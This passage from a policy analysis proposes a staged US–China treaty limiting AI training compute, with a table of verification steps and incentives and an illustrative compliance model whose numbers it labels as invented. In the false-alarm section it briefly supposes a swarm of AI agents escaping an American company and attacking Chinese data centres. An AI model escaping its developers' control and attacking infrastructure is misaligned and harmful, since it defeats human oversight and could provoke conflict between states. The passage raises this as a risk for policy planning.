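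| Goldstein and Salib | Throttling | A deal that binds both countries | A later US government could throttle China again |
| Scher and colleagues | Export controls, sanctions and disruption of banned projects | Equal ceilings and a joint role in running the agreement | Either country could still attack on its own reading of the evidence |

### A package in three stages

The illustrative package below uses the draft treaty's fixed ceilings and the pacing plan's resident evaluators. Its dates and amounts are starting points for negotiation. The first stage sets no ceiling, so the presidents could approve it when they meet at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, shortly before their trade truce expires.

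China can also threaten to restrict exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics, because it dominates their supply. In 2025 it agreed to remove its export controls on them, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), but the two countries were still arguing over supplies a year later. Under the package, each state would therefore give up a threat as well as accept a limit.

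| | January–June 2027 | July 2027–June 2028 | July 2028–December 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | None. Both declare data centres above 10 megawatts and announce training runs above 10^26 operations | No run above 10^26 | The ceiling falls to a third of its previous level each July, reaching about 1.2 × 10^24 in 2031 |
| Verification | Satellites, power use and chip sales records | Resident inspectors at declared sites, plus 20 challenge visits a year in each country | The same, and any group of over 1,000 chips must be in a monitored building |
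| China receives | The $30 billion tariff cut, protected from other disputes, and no new chip controls | Rented computing power in a third country, prepaid for two years | A US law suspending chip and investment controls while inspectors certify compliance |
| The US receives | No new rare-earth controls, and a list of China's large sites | Two-year rare-earth licences, and a verified Chinese limit | Rare-earth licences for the whole stage, and inspectors at Chinese chip factories |
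| A state that betrays the other forfeits | Its tariff cuts and its protection from new controls | Those, and a deposit held by a third party | A larger deposit, including American chips held abroad |
| Response to a suspected breach | Questions through the incident channel, with five days to answer | A pause within hours and a visit within a day. Penalties need a second kind of evidence | The same, extended to other large sites if inspectors cannot locate the run |
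| Way to back down | An amnesty for undeclared chips until 30 June | A private finding first, so that the government can announce its own correction | Conversion of banned projects to permitted research |
| Notice to leave | 30 days | Four months | Six months, with both sides recovering their deposits at the same pace |

A technical panel would judge violations, and neither country could choose a majority of its members. From the second stage, each country would also promise not to sabotage the other's data centres unless the panel had confirmed a violation.

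The falling ceiling offsets the estimated threefold yearly improvement in training methods. Because the agreement includes the schedule from the start, each reduction is an agreed term rather than a new demand. By 2031 the ceiling is close to the draft treaty's 10^24.

Under an equal ceiling, the United States could still carry out more permitted runs than China because it would have more computing power. Rhodium expects it to have about seven times as much as Chinese firms in 2027 if it sells them access, enough for about seven times as many runs. The agreement could promise that this ratio will fall to five by 2030, Rhodium's figure for a scenario in which the United States sells access and China's own chip production is weak. China would still be behind, but it would have a published path for catching up. If China's factories produced more than that scenario assumes, the ratio would fall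 further without American help.

### Would each state comply?

A state complies if (r − q)P + sW exceeds k. The punishment P is tighter chip controls for China and a cut in rare-earth supplies for the United States. The reward W is mainly the other state's restraint, plus the trade and computing access in the package, and s is the chance of receiving it. The disadvantage of complying, k, includes the loss of its lead for the United States and the danger of staying second for China. The numbers are invented. "Today" means that one state demands the 10^26 ceiling with only the existing understandings in place.

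| State and terms | r | q | P | s | W | (r − q)P + sW | k | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, today | 0.9 | 0.8 | 60 | 0.2 | 40 | 14 | 50 | Refuses |
| China, package | 0.9 | 0.3 | 60 | 0.6 | 40 | 60 | 50 | Complies |
| US, today | 0.6 | 0.3 | 50 | 0.3 | 40 | 27 | 50 | Refuses |
| US, package | 0.6 | 0.1 | 50 | 0.75 | 40 | 55 | 50 | Complies |

If Washington relied on throttling alone and left its promises as they are, the harm P would have to exceed 420, seven times the value assumed here, before China complied. Harsher controls would probably also raise q.

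The United States has the smaller margin, 5. It complies mainly because it expects inspectors to show that China is complying too, and it would refuse if s fell from 0.75 to 0.6. Its real k may also be higher than 50. Trump said in Shenzhen that he opposed strong regulation of superintelligence and would not allow it, so under the present government the package could fail before anyone signed the second stage.

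### A false alarm

Suppose inspectors test 100 large sites in each country every month. At the 5 percent false-alarm rate used earlier, the panel would pause about three innocent sites a year in each country, even after a second independent test. The package can still work if the pauses last days and the owners receive compensation. China would keep complying until its estimate of q rose from 0.3 to about 0.47. The United States would tolerate less mistreatment, with a limit of 0.2.

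A more dangerous false alarm could start with the kind of accident that worries Amodei. If a swarm of agents escaped from an American company and attacked Chinese data centres, Beijing might mistake this for the sabotage that Washington had promised not to commit. The incident channel would need staff on both sides at all hours, with authority to order a company to shut down its system. Evaluators already inside the company could confirm that nobody had ordered the attack. The package would fail if China retaliated before it got an explanation through the channel, and as of December 2026 neither government had said publicly who would respond to calls on it.

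### A new president in January 2029

The third stage begins six months before the next US president takes office. If American relief depended only on regulations, China might expect the new government to cancel it. If q rose to 0.5 and s fell to 0.4, the left side of the condition would fall to 40 and China would leave. If Congress had already passed the suspension law, and a third party held a deposit that the new president would lose by breaking the agreement, q might rise only to 0.35 and s fall only to 0.55. The left side would then be 55, enough to keep China in the agreement.

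Congress therefore has to vote on the law before July 2028, when the ceiling starts to fall. A refusal by Congress is the most predictable way for the package to fail, because the Democrats who take control in January 2027 would have to agree on the law with a Republican president, and members of both parties have supported tougher chip controls. If Congress does refuse, China should be free to remain in the second stage without penalty.

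American policy can also change without an election. Within a few weeks in November 2026, leaks about the head of Nvidia helped the Treasury win a dispute over chip controls that it had been losing. Rhodium thinks the most likely future is a muddle, in which fear of Chinese retaliation and shifting influence in the White House prevent the United States from committing to either selling access or enforcing strict controls. This would keep q high even if no president repudiated the agreement.

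### A secret site

Suppose inspectors find 20,000 undeclared H200 chips in China. Under the second-stage ceiling of 10^26, those chips would need about 145 days to complete a banned run, so inspectors would have a fair chance of finding them before the run finished. They could seal the site, China would lose part of its deposit, and the agreement could continue. But American confidence would fall, and the United States would leave if s dropped below about 0.62, so China would have to accept more challenge visits to restore that confidence.

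At the 2031 ceiling, the same chips could finish a banned run in under two days. Inspectors would almost certainly arrive too late, and the panel could only guess how many runs had already taken place. Better records help, but even if inspectors traced 99 percent of the world's 20.2 million advanced chips, the rest would be enough for ten sites of this size.

The last two reductions in the ceiling should therefore each take effect only after inspectors have traced an agreed share of chips and gone a year without finding a large hidden site. Keeping the higher ceiling until then would permit more capable models, but a lower one that nobody could check would mostly restrain the state that obeyed it.

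### A sudden jump in capability

Suppose an American company finds a training method that is 20 times as efficient. A run at the ceiling of 10^26 operations would then achieve what used to take 2 × 10^27. The company would gain nearly three years of expected progress at once without violating the agreement.

The discovery would raise k for both countries. China would be restraining itself while the United States moved further ahead, and if China's k rose from 50 to 70, it would leave the agreement. The United States would have more to gain by dropping the ceiling, so its k might rise above 55 and it would leave too. The deposits would be too small to keep either country in, because their size reflects what each stood to gain before the discovery.

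An emergency clause could help with a smaller jump. If evaluators found that models were improving much faster than expected under the schedule, the panel would pause the largest runs in both countries and lower the ceiling to match. The evaluators could report the size of the improvement without revealing the method. But companies in each country would have to accept that people inside their laboratories were reporting to a panel with members from the other country. Lowering the ceiling also wouldn't stop copies of the model that had already been trained from continuing to do AI research.

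If the jump gave one country a decisive strategic advantage, the package would fail altogether. How likely that is depends on how quickly a lead could grow. Gradual progress would leave time for all three stages, but if the change took only months, the two governments would need the third stage's inspections in 2027, before either had seen the other keep any promises.
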